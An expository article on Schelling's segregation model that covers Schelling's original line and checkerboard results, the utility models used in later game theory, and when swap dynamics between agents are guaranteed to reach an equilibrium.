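# Schelling's segregation model and swap dynamics

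## What is Schelling's model, and what did it show?

Schelling's segregation model shows how two groups of people can end up living apart when each person cares only about a few nearest neighbours. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked it out by hand at the end of the 1960s, using rows of symbols on paper and counters on a board. Each person in the model, called an agent, belongs permanently to one of two types (black and white, in the case Schelling had in mind). An agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours share its type, and moves otherwise. The model has no central planning, laws, landlords or income differences. Even so, agents who would be content in an evenly mixed neighbourhood mostly end up in neighbourhoods where their own type is a large majority.

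### The line

In *Models of Segregation* (1969), Schelling used a column of random digits to write out a row of 35 plusses and 35 zeros. (Later summaries sometimes give fewer agents, such as the 60 in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* by Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), but Schelling's own papers have 70.) An agent's neighbourhood is the eight agents nearest to it, four on each side, or fewer near the ends of the row. The agent is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own type. This minimum share is called the threshold, τ, so here τ = 1/2.

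Discontented agents take turns, from left to right. An agent that is still discontented when its turn comes moves to the nearest point where half of its new neighbours would be of its own type, inserting itself between two agents. The gap it leaves then closes. Agents do not anticipate other agents' moves, and those who become discontented during a round get their turn in the next one.

At the start, 24 of the 70 agents in the row were discontent by the 1969 count, or 26 by the recount in a longer paper, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971). After the first round, eight agents were newly discontent. After the second, everybody was content, and the row consisted of six solid clusters with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members. Adding up every agent's neighbours gives 540, of whom 440 were of the same type as the agent in question. That is 81.5%, the source of the "roughly 80%" that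 people usually quote for τ = 1/2. Thirty of the 70 agents had no neighbour of the other type.

The agents' demands did not require this segregation, since well-mixed rows would have satisfied almost all of them. In a row that alternates plus, zero, plus, zero, exactly half the neighbours of every agent away from the ends are of its own type. The same is true in a row of alternating pairs, and alternating blocks of five would also meet the demands. The agents' moves instead produced blocks averaging twelve.

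Schelling also tried groups of unequal size. When he removed 17 of the zeros at random, the remaining 18 gathered into a single block within one round. As a minority shrinks, the number of places where four of its members lie close together by chance falls faster than the minority itself, so its members move to the same few places.

### The checkerboard

Squeezing in between two neighbours does not work well in two dimensions, because it is unclear who should shift and in which direction. So in 1971 Schelling gave his agents empty squares to move to. The board had 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 of its 208 squares occupied. An agent's neighbourhood was now the eight squares around its own, and vacant squares did not count. A discontented agent moved to the nearest vacant square that met its demand, with distance measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

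With τ = 1/2 again, 53% of one type's neighbours and 46% of the other's were initially of their own type, about what would be expected by chance. In one run, these shares rose to five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of agents with no neighbour of the other type rose from 13 to 54. In a second run, the agents started from the same board but moved in a different order, and two-thirds of them ended with no neighbour of the other type. The order of moves greatly changed the map but had little effect on its general character.

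What happened under other demands is less well known, and some of it is more surprising than the headline result.

- When agents asked for only about a third of their neighbours to be alike, segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. At a demand of one-half the ratio was above four to one.
- When one type was more demanding than the other, it ended up only a little more separated (2.5 like neighbours to one unlike, against 2 to one). Contact is mutual. Every white agent next to a black agent is also a black agent next to a white one, so one side cannot withdraw alone.
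- When agents wanted three of their own type among the eight surrounding squares and did not care at all who or what filled the other five, like neighbours still came to just over 75%. Dislike of the other type is not needed.

Schelling ran these experiments on a tabletop and warned that the samples were too small for serious generalisation. Computer simulations have since reproduced the central result, though it depends on more conditions than textbook versions suggest. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026) ran 54 variants of the moving rules. In 14 of them, the town changed from mixed to segregated at some threshold, typically between 0.35 and 0.5, and stayed segregated at every higher one. In another 20, the town segregated but then changed back towards mixing at a higher threshold, somewhere from 0.5 to 0.8, because the agents had become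 so demanding that hardly any vacant square suited them and they could no longer sort themselves. Ten variants never segregated, and the remaining ten fell into different classes depending on how far agents could search.

The psychologist James Sakoda put social groups on a checkerboard before Schelling did. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traced the idea to an early version in Sakoda's 1949 dissertation. Sakoda published a full version in 1971, one issue before Schelling's model appeared in the same journal. Sakoda's agents have positive, neutral or negative attitudes to each group, and they take everyone on the board into account but give less weight to those farther away. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is in a certain sense a special case of Sakoda's.

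### How one move leads to another

Mild demands produce strong separation because every move alters two neighbourhoods, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters.

When τ = 1/2, an agent on the checkerboard with eight neighbours, four of them its own type, is just content. If one of those four leaves and the square stays empty, the agent has three like neighbours out of seven, or 43%, and becomes discontent without having moved. Where the mover settles, an agent of the opposite type that had three like neighbours out of six now has three out of seven, so it becomes discontent too. The mover's former neighbours of the other type and its new neighbours of its own type have less reason to move. All four effects favour sorting, and nothing pushes the other way, because under a threshold rule no agent leaves because too many of its neighbours are like itself.

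Schelling pointed out that raising the threshold strengthens this in three ways. More agents are discontent at the start. Each mover settles among more of its own type, and so becomes a like neighbour to more agents. Each move also leaves more of the previously content agents discontent. These changes compound, which is how Schelling explained why segregation rises so steeply as the threshold goes from about 35% to 50%.

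*Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (Rifaki, 2026) quantifies part of the chain. Let R be the average number of same-type neighbours whom one departure makes discontent. Each of them leaves and makes R more discontent on average, so one departure leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) moves, including the first, as long as R is below 1. On a board that is 90% full, with equal numbers of each type placed at random, R is 0.29 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.37 at 0.30, which gives about 1.4 and 1.6 moves. At a threshold near 0.375, R rises above 0.6, and the predicted chain is longer than 2.5 moves.

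To test the formula, Rifaki took boards that had settled, moved one contented agent, and measured the resulting chain of moves, repeating this 2,000 times for each threshold. Up to a threshold of 0.325, the average chain length was within about 15% of the prediction. From 0.375 upwards, the formula predicted chains about twice as long as the real ones, probably because chains run into each other. The median chain had length one at every threshold, so a typical departure unsettles no other agent, and a few long chains account for most of the rearranging.

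Once the types have separated, they stay separated. An agent who moved alone into the other type's area would be in a tiny minority there. A whole group could move together and be content, but without an agreement, "somebody has to move first and nobody will," as Schelling put it.

### Why only certain thresholds matter

An agent with k neighbours, j of them of its own type, has a share of j/k. Since k runs from 1 to 8, there are only 23 possible shares from 0 to 1, including both ends. No agent can have a share of 0.46, for example. Changing the threshold can therefore change which agents are satisfied only when it crosses one of these 23 values.

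The whole outcome inherits these steps, as Rifaki proved. Fix the starting board, and fix the random numbers that decide who moves when and to which vacant square. Then choose two thresholds with none of the 23 fractions between them. On the starting board every agent's share is one of the fractions, so it lies above both thresholds or below both, and the same agents are discontent in either case. They move in the same order to the same squares, which gives the same board after the first step. The argument then applies to that board, and to the next one, and so on to the end. The two histories are identical move for move. (In Rifaki's version a discontented agent goes to any vacant square at random. The reasoning carries over to Schelling's rule, because checking whether a vacant square is good enough also means comparing one of the fractions with τ.)

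No possible fraction of like neighbours lies between 3/7 and 1/2, so agents who demand 44% behave exactly like agents who demand 50%. Raising the demand to 51% does change behaviour, because an agent with eight neighbours then needs five like neighbours instead of four. If the board has no vacancies and no edges, every agent has eight neighbours, so the only possible fractions are eighths.

Rifaki found the largest jumps at thresholds of 1/4 and 3/8, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides the type of each of an agent's eight neighbours. The chance that at most one neighbour is the same type as the agent is 9/256, or 3.5%. The chance is 14.5% for at most two and 36% for at most three. Raising the threshold just past 1/4 therefore makes about four times as many agents discontent at the start, and raising it just past 3/8 more than doubles that number again.

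It also follows that there is no single Schelling threshold, and the popular figure of about one-third roughly fits some set-ups but is wrong for others. Rifaki's boards change most sharply near 0.275. In simulations by Boke and colleagues, whose agents look at a neighbourhood of some 300 squares, the change comes near 0.35 when agents search the whole board at random and near 0.45 when they take the closest suitable square, as Schelling's did. The mix of agents varies less by chance in larger neighbourhoods, so fewer agents start out discontent at any given threshold below one-half. Moving to the closest suitable square keeps each disturbance local.

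### Utility, equilibrium and three kinds of preference

Besides a rule for who moves, asking whether segregation is wasteful requires a measure of how well off each agent is and a way to describe towns other than lines and checkerboards. Game theorists have supplied both. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, 2019) gives the definitions that much of the later work shares.

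The town is a graph, which is a set of places, called nodes, with an edge joining each pair of neighbours. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. In a regular graph, every node has the same degree, as on a ring or on a grid that wraps around so that opposite sides meet. Schelling's line and board are not quite regular, because places at the ends of the line and along the border of the board have fewer neighbours.

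An agent's utility is a number that measures how good its current location is for it. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no agent would gain from a permitted move. When agents move by swapping places and there are no vacancies, this means that no two agents would both be strictly better off after a swap. An equilibrium can have high or low social welfare.

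What remains is how utility depends on the share of like neighbours, and here the literature divides three ways.

Schelling's own rule is a threshold preference. Boke and colleagues write it as a step: utility 0 below τ and 1 from τ upwards. All of the results so far in this section assume it, apart from the agents who wanted a fixed number of like neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues use a graded preference, under which utility simply equals the share, so an agent with six like neighbours out of eight has utility 0.75 and would always prefer seven. (They also describe a version in between, where utility rises with the share up to τ and is flat after that.)

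Under a single-peaked preference, an agent's utility is highest at some mixed share of its own type and falls on both sides. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*, adopted this preference because survey answers suggest that many people favour mixed neighbourhoods. They call the best share Λ and set utility to 0 when the share is 0 or 1. Utility rises strictly up to the peak, then falls along a mirror image of the same curve, rescaled to fit the remaining range: p(x) = p(Λ(1 − x)/(1 − Λ)) for any share x above Λ. If Λ is 1/3, for instance, a share of 2/3 is as good as 1/6, because each is halfway between the peak and its end of the scale. They count an agent as part of its own neighbourhood, so four like neighbours out of eight make a share of 5/9, which matters when comparing results with other papers.

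| Share of same-type neighbours | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold preference (τ = 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded preference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Single-peaked preference (straight sides, peak at 1/2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Schelling had tried preferences close to those in the last row in 1971. One set of his agents most preferred to have five neighbours of their own kind out of eight, then four or six equally, then three or seven, and so on. The agents needed many more moves than before to reach a stable pattern, and the patterns were more intricate.

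A ring of 70 agents, 35 of each type, shows how much the choice of preference matters. Each agent has four neighbours on either side and does not count itself. The two types can alternate strictly or form two solid blocks. Under the threshold preference in the table, social welfare is 70 in both arrangements, which is the maximum. Under the graded preference, alternation gives 35 and the two blocks give 65, because only the 16 agents near the two borders have any unlike neighbours. Under the single-peaked preference, alternation gives 70 and the two blocks give only 10. The two-block arrangement is therefore harmless, nearly ideal or close to the worst possible, depending on the preference, so a theorem about how much welfare agents lose holds only for the preference it assumes.

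## How does swapping differ from moving to an empty place?

On Schelling's checkerboard, a discontented agent moved by itself to a vacant square, which game theorists call a jump. In a swap, two agents exchange places. *Schelling Games on Graphs*, by Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, defines both moves. The main difference is that a swap requires both agents to agree.

An agent jumps to an empty place if it would have strictly higher utility there, without needing any other agent's agreement. The town is in a jump equilibrium when no agent can gain by jumping. A swap is profitable if both agents strictly gain, and the town is in a swap equilibrium when no profitable swap is left. Two agents of the same type never have a profitable swap, because each would take over the other's utility, so if one gained the other would lose.

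Swapping, unlike jumping, requires no empty places, and because a swap can never fill one, models with swaps usually assume that the town is full. The set of occupied places then never changes, and each place keeps the same number of neighbours. On the map, a swap only turns one place from red to blue and another from blue to red. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, describe swaps this way, as two places changing type at once.

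An agent that jumps to an empty place can end up with no neighbours, so the modeller has to decide how happy it is there. Agarwal and colleagues give such an agent utility 0, while Boke and colleagues count it as content. Swapping in a full town avoids this decision, provided every place has a neighbour.

### Towns with almost no empty housing

The usual argument for studying swaps is that real towns have few empty homes to jump to. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) states that less than 1% of housing is vacant in many cities, so people can improve their situation only by swapping. The paper cites no source for the figure, but jump models do behave oddly when the town is nearly full.

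Durrett and Zhang (2014), in *Exact Solution for a Metapopulation Version of Schelling's Model*, model a city of many separate neighbourhoods, each with the same number of houses and no internal geography. A family is content as long as the share of houses in its neighbourhood filled by the other type does not exceed a set limit. Discontented families move readily to vacant houses where they would be content, and contented families hardly ever move somewhere worse. They worked through the case where the limit is 20% and the two types are equally numerous.

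| Share of houses held by each type | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 12% | mixed |
| 12% to 18% | mixed or segregated, depending on the start |
| 18% to 41% | segregated |
| 41% to 48% | mixed or segregated, depending on the start |
| above 48% | mixed |

Segregation becomes inevitable at 18%, although families scattered at random would still be content at that point. Chance produces a few lopsided neighbourhoods, and these are more stable than the mixed ones. The calculation assumes that large neighbourhoods change character only very slowly, an assumption supported by argument but not proved.

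The last row is the relevant one for swaps. When each type holds more than 48% of the houses, only about 4% are empty, and the city goes back to being mixed. Nearly all the families are discontented and keep moving, but there are too few vacancies for a neighbourhood to sort itself before it is disturbed again. Boke and colleagues found a related effect on a grid, where agents who insist on a satisfactory vacancy get stuck at lower thresholds as the board fills up. A jump model of a nearly full town can therefore show mixing that isn't due to tolerance, a problem that swapping avoids because it doesn't require vacancies.

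Swapping removes the need for an empty place, but an agent must instead find a partner who also wants to trade. Households seldom exchange homes directly, so a swap at best represents a chain of sales and lettings with the same result.

### Why the two agents gain equally

With two types and graded preferences, it is fairly easy to find a willing partner. Consider a red agent i and a blue agent j who are not neighbours. Their utilities, U_i and U_j, are the shares of their neighbours who are the same colour as they are.

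1. A share U_j of j's neighbours is blue. Everyone is red or blue, so the remaining share, 1 − U_j, is red.
2. If i moves into j's place, those neighbours are still there. The red agent's new utility is therefore 1 − U_j, and its gain is 1 − U_j − U_i.
3. By the same reasoning j's new utility is 1 − U_i, and its gain is 1 − U_i − U_j.

A swap changes both agents' shares of like neighbours by the same amount, so either both want the swap or neither does, even if the two places have different numbers of neighbours.

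Suppose the red agent and the blue agent each have eight neighbours. Two of the red agent's neighbours are red and five of the blue agent's are blue, so their utilities are 0.25 and 0.625. After the swap, the red agent has three red neighbours and the blue agent has six blue ones, which raises each agent's utility by 0.125. The blue agent had a reason to move even though most of its neighbours were already blue.

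A swap also affects the two agents' neighbours, who have no say in it. Suppose a red agent with 2 red and 6 blue neighbours swaps with a blue agent with 5 blue and 3 red neighbours, and nobody is next to both. Around the red agent's old position, the 2 red neighbours each lose a like neighbour and the 6 blue neighbours each gain one. Around the blue agent's old position, the 5 blue neighbours each lose one and the 3 red neighbours each gain one. In total, the swap leaves nine neighbours better off and seven worse off.

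A swap between unlike agents who are not neighbours is therefore profitable exactly when their utilities add up to less than 1. If a red agent in a swap equilibrium has utility 0.25, every blue agent who is not its neighbour must have utility of at least 0.75.

Neighbours need a correction. If i and j live next to each other, i is one of the red neighbours that make j's place attractive to i, and after the swap j stands where i used to be. The red agent therefore finds one red neighbour fewer than the formula promises. With d_i neighbours at i's old place and d_j at j's, the gains become:

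- for i: 1 − U_i − U_j − 1/d_j
- for j: 1 − U_i − U_j − 1/d_i

In the example with eight neighbours each, the correction is 1/8, which cancels the gain. After swapping, the red agent would still have 2 red neighbours and the blue agent 5 blue ones, so they don't swap.

### When one agent wants to swap and the other does not

The two corrections differ if the neighbours have different degrees, and then one agent can gain from a swap while the other loses. This cannot happen on a regular graph, but it can happen along the border of an ordinary checkerboard. Suppose a red agent on the border has 1 red neighbour out of 5, and the blue agent next to it, one row in, has 5 blue neighbours out of 8. Swapping would raise the red agent's share of like neighbours from 0.2 to 0.25 but lower the blue agent's from 0.625 to 0.6, so the blue agent would refuse.

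A third type breaks the agreement more thoroughly, because a neighbour who is not blue need no longer be red. Suppose the red agent has 2 red, 1 blue and 5 green neighbours, and the blue agent has 2 blue, 4 red and 2 green. The red agent would go from 2 like neighbours to 4. The blue agent would go from 2 to 1. (With several types there is also a choice about whom an agent minds. In one version in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (2019), a threshold model, an agent compares its own type only with the largest other group around it.)

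Changing the preference has an equally large effect. The table shows the same two agents as before, who live apart and have 2 and 5 like neighbours out of 8, under each of the three preferences from the previous section.

| Preference | Red agent's utility | Blue agent's utility | Do they swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (τ = 1/2) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | No, neither gains |
| Graded | 0.25 → 0.375 | 0.625 → 0.75 | Yes |
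| Single-peaked (straight sides, peak at 1/2) | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.5 | No, the blue agent loses |

In the single-peaked row, each agent ends up with the other's old utility. This happens because the red agent's new share of like neighbours is 1 minus the blue agent's old share, and a curve that is symmetric around 1/2 gives both shares the same utility. Whatever one agent gains, the other loses. So if agents most want an even mix and do not count themselves among their neighbours, two agents who are not next-door neighbours never have a profitable swap, however segregated the town is. Next-door neighbours can both gain because of the 1/d correction.

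Under a threshold preference, the effect of a swap depends on whether τ exceeds one-half. If τ is 1/2 or less, two discontented agents of opposite types each have a minority of like neighbours, and if they live apart, a swap gives each a majority and makes both content. At τ = 3/4, a red agent with 3 like neighbours out of 8 and a blue agent with 1 are both discontented, but after a swap the red agent would have 7 and the blue agent only 5. The blue agent would still be discontented, so on a strict reading of the preference it would have gained nothing.

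### Which swaps the rules allow

"Swap" covers several different rules, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

Most of the game-theoretic work uses the rule defined above, under which two agents swap only if both strictly gain. Some papers add further motives. In *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018), agents have a favourite place as well as a threshold preference, and two contented agents will swap if both stay content and both get closer to their favourite places. This can give agents of the same type a reason to swap.

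*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) defines looser swap rules for a related game in which agents have no types and care only about how many neighbours they have. A weak swap requires one agent to gain and the other not to lose. A β-hurting swap lets the partner lose up to a fraction β of its utility, so at β = 1 the partner has no veto. With two types and graded preferences, these rules allow no additional swaps between agents of different types who are not neighbours, because their gains are always equal. The rules would let a badly placed red agent take the place of a well placed red agent, but that would not change the map of types.

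**At each step, two randomly chosen discontented agents of opposite types swap places.** *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* (2015) traces this rule to the economist H. Peyton Young, whose one-dimensional model had no vacancies. Agents have a threshold preference, and a contented agent never swaps, so the pair in the table above would stay put.

Papers differ on whether a swap must benefit both agents. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) describes versions in which both must become content and versions in which they swap regardless. Barmpalias and colleagues require that neither ends up with fewer like neighbours. For agents who aren't neighbours, all these versions coincide when τ is at most 1/2, by the argument above, but they can differ when τ is higher. At τ = 3/4, for example, two agents with 5 like neighbours out of 8 are both discontented, and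 the unconditional rule would move each to a place with only 3, which the other versions forbid.

**The two gain jointly.** Under this rule, two agents swap if the one who gains could compensate the one who loses and still be better off. This compensation matters only where one agent can gain while the other loses. It makes no difference to unlike agents who live apart under graded preferences.

Bilò and colleagues also study local swaps, in which agents can swap only with a neighbour. They take the idea from Schelling and justify it by people's wish to stay near their work or their children's school. Every swap equilibrium is also an equilibrium under local swaps, but the reverse is false. For example, suppose six agents with graded preferences are on a ring in the order red, red, blue, red, red, blue, each with two neighbours. The blue agents have utility 0 and the red agents 1/2. Adjacent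 agents of different colours would each gain 1 − 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 by swapping, so they don't swap. If agents can swap at any distance, a blue agent and a red agent who are not neighbours gain 1/2 each, and one swap produces four reds in a row and two blues together.

### Replacement by a newcomer

Many mathematical papers use a simpler rule in which a single discontented agent leaves town and a newcomer of the other type replaces it, so one place on the map changes colour. Physicists had already studied both processes in models of magnets, and segregation papers often use the physics names, Kawasaki dynamics for swaps and Glauber dynamics for replacement.

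Replacement makes the town an open system, because new residents of both types must come from outside. *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* assumes that the supply is limitless. Barmpalias and colleagues justify replacement in more everyday terms by supposing that unhappy residents move within the city if there is a suitable place and otherwise leave, while outsiders fill the gaps.

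On a ring where agents have threshold preferences and count as part of their own neighbourhood, the same results have been proved for swapping and replacement when the threshold τ is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, except for values so close to it that an agent needs no extra neighbour of its own type, the outcomes differ. Swapping leads to complete segregation, with all agents of one type in a single block, even if agents at the borders keep swapping. Replacement leaves only one type on the ring.

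When newcomers replace discontented agents, the borders between red and blue blocks can drift until one type is gone. With w neighbours on each side, the last red agent before a blue block has w red neighbours, so counting itself, w + 1 of the 2w + 1 agents are red, barely more than half. If agents demand a larger share, it is discontented and a blue newcomer replaces it. This shifts the border by one place and leaves the next red agent in the same position. Swapping cannot eliminate a type, because every agent who leaves one place moves to another. Magnets behave similarly below a critical temperature. According to *Opinion Dynamics and Sociophysics* (2007), flipping single sites ends with one colour dominant, while exchanging pairs ends with two large domains.

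### What recent models find when the movement rule changes

Boke and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of movement rules. All of their 54 variants are jumps, so they do not test swapping directly, but they do show how much depends on details that many papers mention only in passing. The variants combine four choices:

- whether an agent looks at the nearest vacancies first, at random ones, or at something in between
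- whether it accepts any vacancy, any that improves its share of like neighbours, or only one that meets its threshold
- whether it can inspect one vacancy, a limited number, or as many as it likes
- whether several agents can occupy the same square

At high thresholds, whether the town segregated depended on which vacancies agents would accept. Agents who took any vacancy were almost all discontented, so they kept moving at random and the town stayed mixed. Agents who held out for a satisfactory vacancy hardly moved, so the town also stayed mixed. Agents who accepted any improvement segregated. They moved to slightly better areas, which made those areas better still for others of their type, until they reached places that satisfied them.

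However, this comparison does not quite isolate the movement rule. An agent who accepts any improvement behaves as if its utility rose gradually up to the threshold, and Boke and colleagues describe the change as a relaxation of the utility function.

Vacancies give agents somewhere to go, and they also make neighbourhoods smaller, so each arrival or departure counts for more. Letting agents share squares separates these effects, because agents no longer need vacancies to move. Agents who insisted on a satisfactory place could then segregate on fuller boards and at higher thresholds than before, which suggests that a shortage of places had been holding them back. Sharing made no difference for agents who took any vacancy.

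In *Relocation without preference*, Cao and Cortez (2026) remove the choice of destination, so a family that leaves its house moves to a random empty one. Like Durrett and Zhang, they use separate neighbourhoods without geography. A family leaves at rate β + λm, where m is the number of families of the other type in its neighbourhood, λ measures intolerance and β is the rate at which people move for unrelated reasons. The model has no thresholds or utilities.

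According to the abstract, segregation can emerge even so, but Cao and Cortez prove this only for neighbourhoods of two houses with β = 0. In that case, only mixed pairs break up, so they die out. They do so at a rate of at least λ times the share of houses that are empty, so vacancies are again the bottleneck.

In very large neighbourhoods, where the departure rate depends on the other type's share instead of its number, blind moves can preserve segregation but do not create it. With β = 0, red and blue families leave any given neighbourhood in equal numbers, since each red family reacts to the blue ones and each blue family to the red. They also arrive in equal numbers, so a neighbourhood that starts with a red surplus keeps it. If β is above zero, families sometimes move for reasons other than dislike of the other type. These moves wear the surplus away, and all neighbourhoods approach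 the same mix. Cao and Cortez proved this for groups of equal size and saw it in their numerical runs for unequal ones.

van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, opened the town's borders instead. Each square of their grid is empty or holds an agent of type A or B, and agents arrive from outside and leave again at fixed basic rates. Each neighbour changes these rates. An in-group effect of strength r_c makes agents more likely to arrive next to their own type and to leave when they are next to the other. An out-group effect of strength r_s does the reverse. Both types follow identical rules, and again there are no utilities.

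When r_c exceeds r_s, like agents cluster, but the two types remain equally common until r_c passes a critical value. Above that value, one type takes over most of the town, and which type does so is random. With equal basic rates of arrival and departure and r_s = 0.5, the critical value in simulations is about 3.8. A rough calculation that treats all squares as independent gives 1.9, so local clustering keeps the two types equally common up to a higher r_c than that calculation predicts. With no out-group effect, the critical value in the simulations was only 0.79.

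## Do swaps always come to rest?

If every place has the same number of neighbours, agents with graded preferences always run out of profitable swaps, whatever order they trade in. If the number of neighbours varies, they may cycle through the same arrangements forever, and some towns have no arrangement in which everybody would stay put. This section assumes graded preferences except where it names another kind.

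### Why swapping ends on a regular graph

The proof relies on counting same-type edges, which are pairs of neighbouring places held by agents of the same type. Suppose a red agent and a blue agent swap.

1. Only two places change colour, so only the edges that touch those two places can change.
2. Before the swap, the same-type edges at the red agent's place lead to its red neighbours, and those at the blue agent's place lead to its blue neighbours. This counts no edge twice, because an edge between the two agents themselves would join a red agent to a blue one.
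3. The same holds after the swap. The number of same-type edges therefore changes by the red agent's gain in like neighbours plus the blue agent's gain.
4. On a regular graph, a larger share of like neighbours means a larger number of them. If both agents profit, each gains at least one like neighbour, and the swap adds at least two same-type edges.

The number of same-type edges cannot exceed m, the total number of edges on the map, so there can be at most m/2 swaps. Game theorists call a number that rises with every profitable move a potential function. An equilibrium must also exist, because no profitable swap is possible from the arrangement with the most same-type edges.

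All four steps also work with more than two types. They work for threshold preferences too, because an agent's utility can rise only if its share of like neighbours does. Echzell and colleagues used this count in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* to prove that swapping ends within m steps on regular graphs for any number of types. Single-peaked preferences are different because agents may prefer a smaller share. Bilò and colleagues found a ring with no equilibrium for a peak above 1/2, but swapping ends on regular graphs when the peak is at most 1/2.

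A ring of eight agents shows the count at work. Each agent has two neighbours, and place 8 is next to place 1.

| | Places 1 to 8 | Same-type edges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | R B R B R R B B | 2 |
| After places 3 and 4 swap | R B B R R R B B | 4 |
| After places 1 and 3 swap | B B R R R R B B | 6 |

In the first swap, both agents go from no like neighbours to one. In the second, the red agent goes from none to one and the blue agent from one to two. The two colours are now fully segregated, and six of the eight edges join like agents. This is the maximum, because a ring with both colours has at least two edges that join unlike agents.

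The proof guarantees that swapping stops, but the final arrangement depends on which agents swap first. If places 2 and 3 swap first, the ring instead becomes R R B B R R B B. Every agent then has exactly one like neighbour, so no further swap is profitable, and swapping stops after one step with only four same-type edges.

### Why the proof fails when degrees differ

The fourth step is valid only if every place has the same degree. Suppose a blue agent lives on a leaf, a place with one neighbour, and that neighbour is red. Suppose also that a red agent lives elsewhere, on a hub with ten neighbours, eight of them red.

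| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Blue agent | 0 of 1 (utility 0) | 2 of 10 (utility 0.2) |
| Red agent | 8 of 10 (utility 0.8) | 1 of 1 (utility 1) |
| Same-type edges at the two places | 8 | 3 |

Both agents gain 0.2, but the number of same-type edges falls by five. The red agent goes from eight red neighbours to one, which is an improvement only because its utility depends on the share of its neighbours that are red rather than the number.

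The proof would work on every map if agents cared instead about the number of like neighbours, or about that number minus the number of unlike neighbours. The difference equals twice the number of like neighbours, minus the agent's degree. When two agents swap, they exchange degrees, so the degrees cancel when their gains are added, and the number of same-type edges must rise. Agarwal and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists under the difference rule.

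### A town that cannot settle

Agarwal and colleagues found a town that has no equilibrium under graded preferences, so no choice of count can make the proof work for all maps. The town's map is a tree with ten places, in which a root is joined to three middle places that each have two leaves. Five agents are red and five are blue.

With three middle places and two colours, at least two of the places must hold agents of the same colour. Say this colour is red, and call the two places M1 and M2. There are three cases.

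1. M1 and M2 each have at least one blue leaf. The red agent on M1 has a utility below 1, and the blue agent on M2's leaf has utility 0. If they swap, the red agent has M2 as its only neighbour and gets utility 1. The blue agent is now next to M1's blue leaf, so its utility is above 0.
2. One of them, say M1, has two red leaves, and the root is blue. M1, its leaves and M2 account for four of the five red agents, so M2 has at least one blue leaf. The red agent on M1 has utility 2/3 and the blue agent on M2's leaf has 0. A swap raises them to 1 and 1/3.
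3. M1 has two red leaves, and the root is red. This uses up all five red agents, so both of M2's leaves are blue, as is the whole third branch. The red agent on the root has utility 2/3 and a blue agent on M2's leaf has 0. Again, a swap raises them to 1 and 1/3.

These cases cover every arrangement, so somebody always wants to trade. The agents can, for example, follow this loop:

| | Root | Branch 1 (middle, leaves) | Branch 2 (middle, leaves) | Branch 3 (middle, leaves) |
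|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | R, RR | R, BB | B, BB |
| The root swaps with a leaf of branch 2 | B | R, RR | R, RB | B, BB |
| The middle of branch 1 swaps with the blue leaf of branch 2 | B | B, RR | R, RR | B, BB |

The last row is the first row with the colours exchanged and the branches in a different order, so the agents can repeat the same two steps for ever. In every row, six of the nine edges are same-type. In each swap, the red agent goes from two like neighbours to one and the blue agent from none to one, so the number of same-type edges does not change.

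The example disproved a theorem in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018), where Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor had claimed that agents without favourite places have an equilibrium on every map, for jumps as well as swaps. Agarwal and colleagues corrected the claim in a footnote. They also built trees without a swap equilibrium for every number of types from three upwards. The tree for three types has 21 agents.

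Maps that are not trees can also lack an equilibrium. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria in Schelling Games*, described a map with three hubs, all joined to one another, and three leaves on each hub. With five red and seven blue agents, it has no equilibrium. A hub and its leaves make four places, and neither five nor seven is divisible by four, so at least one leaf agent must differ from its hub and have utility 0. That agent can always find a partner who gains from swapping with it. With four red and eight blue agents, each hub can share a colour with all its leaves, and then nobody wants to swap. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on the number of agents of each colour as well as on the map.

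### Which other maps are safe?

In all of these examples, some agents with a majority of like neighbours still want more. With two types and a threshold of at most 1/2, such agents would be content, and swapping would end on every map. Only discontented agents swap, and if the two live apart, both go from a minority of like neighbours to a majority, so the number of same-type edges rises. (For next-door neighbours the sums are tighter, but the count still rises by at least one.)

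Bilò and colleagues studied graded preferences on several nearly regular maps. The table compares their results with those for regular graphs and trees. Its last column covers towns where agents can swap only with a neighbour.

| Map | Does an equilibrium always exist? | Does swapping always end? | Is there always an equilibrium if only neighbours swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular graph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
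| Degrees differ by at most one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rectangular grid, four neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rectangular grid, eight neighbours, two types | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tree | No | No | Yes |

The second row includes the line, where the two end places have one neighbour and all the others have two. An agent who moves to a place with one more neighbour must gain at least one like neighbour, or its share would not rise. An agent who moves the other way cannot lose a like neighbour. Going from 3 like neighbours out of 5 to 2 out of 4, for example, would lower its share. Each swap therefore adds at least one same-type edge, so trading ends within m swaps.

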